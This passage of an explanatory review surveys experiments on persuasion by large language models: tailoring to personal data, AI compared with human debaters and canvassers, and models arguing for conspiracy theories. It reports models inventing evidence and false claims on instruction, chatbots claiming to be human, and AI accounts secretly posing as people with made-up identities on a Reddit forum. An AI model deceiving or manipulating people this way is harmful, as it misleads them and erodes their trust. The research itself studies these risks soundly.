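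Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested generic, correctly tailored and wrongly tailored messages against a control group. GPT-4 wrote 200-word messages on four policy issues while participants waited, using between one and nine demographic and political facts for the tailored versions. On average, the generic message moved people 6.20 percentage points, the correctly tailored one 4.83 and the wrongly tailored one 3.12. Only the gap between the generic and the wrongly tailored message was statistically significant.

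On digital privacy, correctly tailored messages moved people 8.02 points and the generic message moved them 6.37, a difference that chance could explain. Wrongly tailored messages moved people 8.03 points, so the difference is not evidence that matching a message to its recipient helped. On sanctions against China, tailoring made the message less persuasive. The generic message moved people 11.94 points and the correctly tailored one 7.29.

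### Ads for extraverts

A paper by Matz and colleagues is among the most cited sources for the opposite conclusion. In one of its seven experiments, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone ads written by GPT-3, such as an ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and an ad for someone "reserved and quiet". The more extraverted people were, the more they preferred the ad for extraverts. The same held for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

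This is good evidence that a model can write text that suits a personality. It doesn't show that tailoring ads would help a campaign, because people weren't offered a generic ad for comparison, and the test measured their opinions of the ads, not whether the ads changed their minds.

Matz and colleagues made later experiments stricter. When people saw the ads one at a time, they said they would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. In the strictest version, 320 people each saw only one of two iPhone ads and one of two speeches on climate change. They still rated messages that matched their personality as more effective, but matching no longer had a significant effect on what they said they would pay or donate. For the phone, the effect was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.27. That interval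 just includes the earlier effect of 0.26, so the results don't clearly conflict. Only the last experiment compared tailored ads with generic ones, using ads for trainers and a weekend in Rome.

### What the 81% compares

The 81.2% rise in odds mentioned earlier comes from the other study usually cited for gains from tailoring, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In it, 900 Americans debated online for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant. The topics ranged from school uniforms to more divisive political questions, and sides were assigned at random. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

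The baseline for the 81.2% is a debate between two humans who had no facts about each other. The figure therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 facts about its opponent.

Suppose 30% of people who debate a human end up above some level of agreement with their opponent. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Raising the odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which means 44% of people (0.78 ÷ 1.78) would end up above that level. The last column of this table applies the same calculation to each type of opponent.

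| Opponent | Change in odds (95% interval) | Share, if the baseline is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human without facts | Baseline | 30% |
| Human with facts | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) | 27% |
| GPT-4 without facts | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) | 34% |
| GPT-4 with facts | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) | 44% |

The last two rows differ only in tailoring, and Salvi and colleagues compared them directly (p = 0.04). Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.49, so the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. In the example, that raises the share from 34% to 44%. About 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and a p-value of 0.04 with that estimate implies a confidence interval from almost no gain to roughly a doubling of the odds.

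The paper also reports that tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This figure restates the same result (1.812 ÷ 2.812) and excludes cases where the two were equally persuasive.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* first correctly describes the 81.2% figure as a comparison with a human who had no personal data, but later omits the word "human" and attributes the whole rise to personalization. It also calls the figure a rise in the "probability" of persuasion, when it is a rise in the odds. Starting from a 30% probability, the paper's wording would mean a rise to 54% instead of 44%. The researchers used the figure to decide how many participants they needed, but their own experiment had no untailored model, so it could not test what tailoring adds.

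The debate format is another difficulty, because in every condition except tailored GPT-4, people tended to move towards the side they had just argued for. Defending a position for ten minutes can itself be persuasive, so tailored GPT-4 may have succeeded partly by stopping people from persuading themselves of their assigned side. That effect is real but may not carry over to someone reading a post or asking a chatbot a question.

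### Larger experiments, smaller gains

Argyle and colleagues tested tailoring in two experiments with 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration in one experiment and on politics in the classroom in the other. The persuasive messages and chats mostly shifted people's views by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored message did about as well as the generic one. The experiments could reliably detect a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit from tailoring.

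The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were large enough to detect a small effect from tailoring. The researchers tailored conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's initial rating and written reasons into the prompt. The second was to train models on conversations that included these and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI. The third was to give the same information to the reward model that chose between replies. Tailoring added 0.43 percentage points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The gain is probably real, but it is about a twentieth of the average effect of a conversation.

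Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, measured donations instead of opinions. Participants saw six short posts, each for a different cancer charity, and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a reader with the opposite profile.

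In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts received no more in donations than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts received less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post. Wrongly tailored posts received 11.0%, practically the same as generic ones. Because donations to all six posts came from the same small bonus, the result shows which posts people favoured, not whether tailoring would raise the total they give.

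It is also unclear whether the model's tailoring produced that gain. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first, but its human writers now wrote tailored posts for people like themselves and competed for a prize. The donation figures combine the model's posts and the human-written ones. Participants rated the persuasiveness of the model's correctly tailored posts at 4.93 out of 7, compared with 4.94 for its generic posts and 4.55 for its wrongly tailored ones.

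| Experiment | What the persuader knew | Gain from correct tailoring over none |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | −1.4 pp, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic and political traits | No significant gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | View and reasons, in some cases nine more facts | +0.43 pp |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | About 49% higher odds |
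| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, sex, politics, religiosity | No significant gain |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | The same | +2.6% of a ten-cent bonus |

Meguellati and colleagues call the evidence on fine-grained targeting mixed, which is fair if every paper counts equally, but some experiments deserve more weight than others. The most precise estimate is among the smallest, and the largest gain comes from a comparison of about 300 people. Pooling the studies can't settle the question yet, because Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that explicitly tailored its messages.

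### Why doesn't it help more?

Teeny and Matz objected that the models in the 2024 experiment may have had the wrong information, arguing that "simple sociodemographics" are a poor substitute for a psychological profile. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answer that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts. They also point out that they measured changes in attitude, which several studies on the other side did not.

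The amount of information about the recipient doesn't explain the pattern. In the 2024 experiment, each additional fact changed the effect by 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine facts did no better than messages based on one. Salvi and colleagues found a gain with only six facts. In the 2025 experiments, the models had the participants' own written reasons, which should be more useful than their age, but tailoring still added less than a point.

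Models may use information about the recipient badly. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile in a pilot, it added the traits together instead of integrating them, so the researchers used only each person's most distinctive trait. Hackenburg and Margetts suspect that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype of each group. Their participants barely noticed the tailoring. Those who read a correctly tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to say it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

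A good generic argument may also leave little for tailoring to add. Earlier research on political messages has often found that different kinds of people respond to the same message in similar ways. If one argument for the tram is the best for nearly everyone, a model that chooses a different one because Ben is 58 will usually make a worse choice. The results on China fit this explanation well, since the generic message there was very strong and tailoring reduced persuasion by more than 4 points.

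Length might matter for the same reason. With 200 words or a nine-minute chat, a model can include several arguments, one of which will probably suit Ben, but with only a sentence or two it has to choose. The two gains in the table that were more than tiny both came from very short texts. GPT-4 wrote one or two sentences per stage in the debates, and the charity posts were limited to 280 characters. Salvi and colleagues also suspect that the facts influenced which issues GPT-4 raised, because its style hardly changed. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, by contrast, tailored and generic messages differed in wording but made largely the same core arguments. This explanation is tentative, since the first charity experiment used equally short posts and found no gain. Researchers could test it by randomly varying both length and tailoring.

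Advance information may also be redundant in a conversation. Once Ben has said that the tram costs too much, the model has more information about his objection than his age could provide. This could explain the small gain in the 2025 conversations, but not the lack of one for static messages. Tailoring did help in the debates, even though people could reply there. They were defending randomly assigned sides, so their replies revealed less about what they really thought, and the six facts may have supplied some of the missing information.

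### Guessing what someone is like

Participants in these experiments supplied their own details. An operator would often have to guess them, and models can guess some of them from ordinary writing. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o posts by 3,511 Debate.org users and about 2,000 Reddit users and asked whether each person was a Republican or a Democrat. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of the model's guesses for a party that are right with the share of that party's supporters it finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

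GPT-4o scored 0.69 on Debate.org and 0.80 on Reddit when guessing from posts in non-political categories. With political posts, it scored 0.75 and 0.83. Its scores were lower when it guessed from a single text (0.65 and 0.62 across all categories), and highest when the researchers combined only its most confident guesses. It guessed better from posts on religion than from posts on sport or music. Some of the revealing words were cultural, such as Tesla and Taylor Swift.

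These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on the general public, because the test included no one in the political middle. The Debate.org users had stated their party, and the Reddit users had written comments that were well received in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

Errors matter because wrong tailoring can do worse than none. If tailoring gains g points when the guess is right and loses l points when it is wrong, it pays only when the share of correct guesses is above

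l ÷ (g + l)

The 2025 conversations suggest that tailoring gains 0.43 points over the generic argument when the operator guesses right, and the 2024 messages suggest that it loses 3.08 when the operator guesses wrong. With those numbers, the operator would have to guess right 88% of the time for tailoring to match the generic argument on average. This is only an illustration, because the first figure comes from conversations, where Ben might correct the mistake, and the second comes from static messages. But it suggests that an operator with guessed data could do better by sending everyone the generic argument.

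### Heart rates and long acquaintance

People also reveal information about themselves without writing anything. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size. The researchers told the participants this only after the second conversation.

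Before that, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, the readings were associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points (interval 0.06 to 1.07) towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale. People moved towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with readings and 12 of 46 without.

However, when the researchers removed the readings, they also removed the model's instructions to infer the person's state, choose a tone and adapt to it. With both the readings and the instructions, the model asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might persuade people regardless of their heart rate. In a pilot, the instructions alone seldom produced replies that judges recognised as adapted to emotion, so the data probably changed what the model wrote. To test whether correct data also made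 the model more persuasive, researchers could give it somebody else's heart rate, the equivalent of wrong tailoring.

Argyle and colleagues suggest other conditions in which tailoring might have a larger effect. A hard-to-obtain fact about someone could matter more than their age or party. Personal knowledge might also work by creating a bond, as when a friend remembers what worries you, in which case giving a stranger your profile would not have the same effect. Their participants met the AI once, for a few minutes at most. The people who texted with a hidden AI for a week had time to come to trust it, but that experiment did not vary what the AI knew about them.

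A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year may have stored details about their job, health and family quarrels. To test how much these details help it persuade, researchers could randomly switch its memory on or off before it discusses a political issue. They would also need to measure trust, because losing access to earlier conversations could annoy users and make the memory look more persuasive than it is.

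Tailoring may also help by getting a person to start reading. A headline about Ben's street could be the reason he opens an article about trams.

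## Comparing models with human persuaders

A campaign that wants a voter to support a tram line could use a chatbot or a volunteer. Researchers can test which is more persuasive, but the result depends on which human persuaders they recruit, what those persuaders stand to gain, and what the study's rules allow them to do.

Online workers are the easiest human persuaders to recruit, and often the weakest. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was compared with other participants, who received no bonus for winning. Without personal data, it was not clearly more persuasive than even these participants.

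*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet and crowd workers persuaded people taking a ten-question quiz. The workers earned a bonus when their quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting, which was sometimes wrong, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers chose the promoted answer on 67.5% of questions when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% when a human was. Despite the bonus, the workers wrote an average of only 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

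Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, which an experiment with only one question could not have shown. The lead was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point per question, to about 4 points by the tenth. People went along with Claude less often once it had argued for an answer they were confident was wrong.

Other researchers compare models with professionally made material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with videos. One was a three-minute clip of a teacher talking about undocumented students who couldn't afford college, which had been very persuasive in earlier research. The others were campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. Across two experiments with 10,417 people, the chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive. This result helps a campaign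 decide whether to replace its ads with chatbots. But a video can't answer objections, so the experiments don't show how persuasive Claude would be compared with a person in conversation.

### An average of seven studies

Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies that compared models with humans, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons in total. The average difference was g = 0.02 in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, so this would be half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

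The 12 results varied far more than chance would explain. I², which estimates how much of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, was 76%. This is not surprising, because the comparisons were very different, including GPT-3's articles against real propaganda, GPT-4 against live debaters and Claude against videos. Nearly half of the participants (8,411) came from the experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the human persuader was a recording.

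Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by the type of model, the subject and whether people could reply. Together these factors accounted for 82% of it, and models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But the researchers estimated five differences from only 12 results, and they warn that their analysis may be fitting chance patterns in the data. It also implied that, other things being equal, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 do better against humans than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

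Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model it found was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three of the Yale researchers behind the video comparison then tested newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and the chatbots clearly beat the ads. The tie in the earlier experiments may have been due as much to short replies and a poor prompt as to the models. In those experiments, the chatbot typed about 260 to 280 words in a typical conversation, and its prompt drew on canvassers' training in listening and building rapport. In the first of the later experiments, it typed 614 words, and its prompt told it either simply to persuade or to use information.

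### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding comparison so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three covered ten UK policy positions. Each participant rated a position, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody learned whether their partner was human. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all had instructions to persuade with information.

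| Human persuaders | Background | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Online recruits | 8.2 pp |
| 87 selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | World championship debaters | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | Staff of a UK firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 5.9 pp |

The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The debaters each held about five practice conversations beforehand but did not learn how persuasive they had been. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week early. They moved people 6.9 points more than the neutral chat did, a little over half the AIs' effect in the same experiment.

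Skill evidently helps, since the AI's lead was smaller over debaters than over random laypeople. But ranking debaters against canvassers would be rash, because the interval for the lead over canvassers (4.3 to 7.5 points) includes the 4.6-point lead over debaters, and the two groups took part in different experiments. When the researchers compared debaters only with the AIs in the same experiment, the lead was 6.0 points.

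The researchers found no individual who did better than the AI, so the human average does not appear to hide an exceptional persuader. They had only about 18 conversations per debater, too few to measure one person precisely. Their stronger evidence is that persuaders within each group seem to have differed little, with an estimated standard deviation of around 0.7 points. Someone two standard deviations above the average debater would still have trailed the AI by about 3 points.

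In the first two experiments, people were more likely to drop out after being matched with a human than with an AI. To check whether this could explain the AI's lead in persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues removed people from the group with less dropout until both groups had kept the same share. They chose the removals that would reduce the AI's lead the most, and the AI was still more persuasive.

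A stronger objection is that the study's rules slowed human persuaders down. To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and they stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. A debater with a week's notes therefore had to retype any prepared argument while the other person waited, although volunteers in a real text campaign could paste it.

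### Slowing the AI down

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than one second. The debaters therefore produced about 34 words a minute, much slower than ordinary speech.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The 43 coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. Uncoached debaters had trailed by 6.0 points, but they had all taken part in the earlier experiment, so the comparison was not randomised. After coaching, debaters' messages were only slightly longer, at 59 words, and their replies were slower.

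The researchers also slowed some of the AIs to the debaters' pace. They delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and aimed for an average of 51 words. Because models are bad at keeping to a word limit, the researchers adjusted the limit every day:

today's limit = (target − p × average so far) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If a model has averaged 57 words halfway through, its new limit is (51 − 0.5 × 57) / 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51. In the end, messages averaged 55 words.

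The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one, which put it level with the coached debaters. It was still persuasive, since the unrestricted AIs moved people 13.9 points on average across the first two experiments, and a loss of 4.2 would leave nearly 10.

This is the best evidence that the AI's lead over skilled people comes from how much it can write in the time available. It doesn't show whether length or speed matters more, because the researchers restricted both together. Testing long replies that arrive slowly and short replies that arrive at once would separate the two effects. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may also have annoyed people, who enjoyed the slowed conversations less.

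### Do more claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text matters because it contains more fact-checkable claims, which their earlier experiments had linked to persuasion. Slowing the AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points.

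The number of claims also accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. The rough interval for this figure is 67% to 97%, which is wide because there were so few groups, but much narrower than in the earlier comparison of eight instructions. The pattern was just as strong among the humans alone, so it is not specific to language models. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and unrestricted AIs (0.9 points, interval −1.1 to 3.0).

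Adding more claims seems to bring diminishing returns. At the earlier estimate of 0.30 points per claim, the AI should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. The newer analysis uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from 12 claims to 24 adds as much as going from 24 to 48.

As in the earlier experiments, however, the researchers did not randomise the number of claims, and shortening an AI's messages removes examples, explanations and answers to objections as well as claims. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the two rise together, so the comparison can't fully separate their effects. Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits Ben, or Ben might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last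 possibility is the most worrying, because the list would then persuade him even if he hardly read it.

Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their quiz, words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", statistically accounted for part of Claude's lead. Such words do not explain the AIs' lead over debaters and canvassers, because those AIs used fewer of them than the humans did, and adjusting for the words did not reduce the lead.

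In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead was 6.0 points. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and those who avoided facts may have known fewer of them, so the comparison doesn't establish whether avoiding facts helps.

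Unlike the debaters, the AIs could not choose their approach. They were instructed to persuade with information, which does not suit every model, as GPT-5's results in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* showed. An AI free to choose might have done better or worse against the debaters.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, decided how much of it to donate to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

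In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. For the donation contest, the researchers therefore changed Claude Opus 4.6's instruction, telling it to explain what an individual donation achieves.

Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The difference of 14.7 pence is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers' claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from very small to more than half of Claude's. Most of the difference came from donors giving more, but the share of people who donated was also 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers.

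It is unclear why Claude did so well. People rated it above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and asking for commitment in small steps. Because Claude scored higher on every technique, the ratings may mostly reflect that people felt convinced.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of a fraction of a pound may not be good evidence about real giving. The firm's own record supports this objection, since its donors gave an average of about £36.50, and from their own money rather than a bonus they had received minutes earlier. The canvassers may be much better at getting people to make these larger donations, which the experiment did not test.

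### Voices, faces and people who know each other

All of these contests took place in text. If the AI wins because it writes faster than people type, its lead should shrink in spoken conversation, because nobody can follow 294 words spoken in a second. In *The AI's Poker Face*, ten-minute conversations with a talking GPT-4o averaged about 1,300 words between both speakers. At the pace of the expert study, the AI alone would write more than that in five messages. However, the spoken experiment had no human persuaders, and its researchers found little other evidence comparing AI voices with people.

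A voice or a face might also help people persuade in other ways, such as by building trust, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit may be small. In earlier political experiments, video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and high-quality listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

Humans outperformed AI most clearly in debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers to AI calls for the first five days and others to human calls from the start. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than the human callers. Humans then took over the AI's cases and recovered most of the difference, but a gap of 0.8 points remained after a month and barely narrowed over the following 11 months.

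The AI callers dated from about 2021, so the result doesn't show that a current model would do worse than humans. The humans also called more often, but even in the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, a better model would have the same problem unless it hid that it was an AI.

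Text experiments have not found such a penalty. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, half of the chatbots said they were human and half said they were AIs, and the two groups were equally persuasive. However, participants only had to give an opinion, not pay a debt or keep a promise.

Linch concludes that AI persuasion in general lies somewhere between the median person and the median professional, because its visible effects in the world are smaller than the experiments suggest. This conclusion depends partly on counting holding attention and building relationships as persuasion, which the experiments don't test because they pay people to take part. Conversations in the first three expert experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would talk to a campaign for that long unpaid. But small effects in the world are weak evidence about skill, because even an excellent persuader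 has little effect if few people listen. Linch reports that when researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit debating forum, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, helped by invented identities such as a trauma counsellor.

The human persuaders in the expert study were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Ana has lived near Ben for years, and he may listen to her about the tram because she has been right before. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective, and that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already trusts.

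## Testing persuasion by false claims

Ben has known Ana for years, which helps him judge whether to believe what she tells him about the tram. He has no such history with a chatbot he uses once, so if its operator instructs it to argue for something false, he can judge the claim only by the argument it gives.

This may be enough, because true conclusions usually have more and better evidence behind them, and people can often tell strong arguments from weak ones. But a persuader free to invent evidence can supply exactly the fact Ben was missing, and Ben can't check it during the conversation.

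To test whether truth gives a persuader an advantage, researchers need the same model to argue for true and false conclusions with similar people. They must therefore mislead some participants and then correct any false beliefs that result. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) warned participants in the consent form that the information might not be accurate, then had a model argue for or against a conspiracy theory. Participants who had heard the case for the theory read that the AI might have used fabricated evidence, and had to confirm that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of a model, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Finally, they rated their belief again so the researchers could check whether the correction had worked.

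One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o gave them invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

### Conspiracy theories argued both ways

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. This kept the researchers from comparing sceptics who heard the case for a theory with believers who heard the case against it. Any difference between those groups might have come from the people rather than the arguments.

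The table shows the average change in belief for every model except GPT-5.2, which mostly did not carry out the task.

| Experiment | Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
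| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. Removing the safeguards made little difference, because standard GPT-4o tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations anyway. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant making a false case.

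The experiments had no group that talked about something unrelated, because earlier research had found almost no change in such groups. This omission matters little for showing that both kinds of persuasion work, but more for comparing them. In the team's earlier work, belief fell by 1.4 points after an unrelated chat. With the same drift, the true effects in the first experiment would be about 15.0 points up and 10.7 down. The drift was probably smaller here, since everyone in the earlier work had started at 50 or above, but it could still easily hide a small advantage for either side.

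The averages also don't show how often people's beliefs changed by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. True arguments more often made people give up the theory, while false ones more often made them slightly more inclined to believe it.

In the first experiment, people rated the model's misleading arguments for the theory stronger than its arguments against it (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more new information from them. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more after the arguments for the theory. This may be because everyone had picked a theory they found partly credible, so the model was agreeing with them when it argued for the theory and challenging them when it argued against it.

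### How well did the corrections work?

The correction lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second. People ended up 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started, so by this measure the correction more than reversed the harm. But people in the first experiment who had heard only the case against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level. Those who were misled first therefore ended up about 6 points more inclined to believe than those who weren't, although the comparison isn't exact, because the corrective model had to rebut particular claims rather than argue against the whole theory.

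In the fourth experiment, both groups received a correction. It again reversed the effect of arguing for the theory but left the effect of arguing against it intact. This is reassuring, because a correction that made people distrust everything they had just heard would have undone both effects.

The correction came under nearly ideal conditions. It followed within minutes, addressed every false claim, and reached people who had just read that the AI had probably misled them. Someone who hears a false claim from a deceptive campaign may never see a correction. The result supports this kind of debriefing as a way to protect participants, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily society could undo the same harm.

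### Restricting a model to accurate claims

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against them barely changed. These participants were recruited separately and were about ten years younger on average than the earlier ones. A difference between the samples probably doesn't explain the fall, though, because it should also have changed the effect of arguing against the theories.

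The instruction worked partly because GPT-4o could distinguish many true claims from false ones. An automated fact-check rated 22.8% of its claims for conspiracy theories false without the instruction and 5.9% with it. In about 15% of conversations with the instruction, the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the rest to produce the overall average rise of 4.6. By this estimate, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the reduction in persuasion, and failures to argue for the theory account for the rest.

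A rise of nearly 8 points from mostly accurate claims is still substantial. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context, or put two true statements side by side so that they imply something false. This is a palter, like Mary's reply about Valentino. Even without the instruction, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points in the quarter of its conversations with the most accurate claims, about as much as in the average conversation.

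The frontier models in the fourth experiment all had permission to invent evidence. When Gemini 3 Pro argued for a conspiracy theory, 88.6% of its claims were false, compared with 82.1% for Grok 4 and 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude nevertheless raised belief the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a higher share of false claims evidently didn't guarantee more persuasion.

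GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations when told to argue for it, and openly refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Costello and colleagues describe this as almost complete refusal, but GPT-5.2 attempted the task in 21.4% of conversations, so an operator who tried many times would sometimes get what they asked for. Still, the result shows that a developer can build a capable model that resists this instruction and can still correct false beliefs.

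### What would people share?

A campaign gains more from a false belief if people pass it on. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote one mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they were to share each one. Nobody published the posts, which kept the experiment from spreading conspiracy theories.

After people heard the case against their theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory had much less effect. The share who would post in its favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points.

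Costello and colleagues estimate that arguing against the theory had 28 times the effect of arguing for it across the whole sample, and about three times the effect in conversations where the model did as instructed. The smaller figure is more useful because GPT-5.2's failure to argue for the theory pulled the average effect of arguing for it close to zero in the whole sample, and dividing by a number close to zero can produce a very large ratio.

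This is probably because people risk their reputation when they post something that may be false, but not when they rate their belief on a slider. Arguing against a theory made people less willing to promote it even when their private belief in it had not fallen. If this holds outside the experiment, false persuasion spreads less easily from person to person than its effect on belief suggests. People's reluctance to post offers less protection against a campaign that contacts them one at a time and doesn't need them to post.

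### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are imperfect for testing persuasion by false claims because a few may be partly true. Liu and colleagues used quiz questions with two possible answers and instructed the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards either the right or the wrong one. Some people took the quiz alone to provide a baseline. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and replaced the forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

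| Persuader | Correct answers without a persuader | When steered towards the right answer | When steered towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
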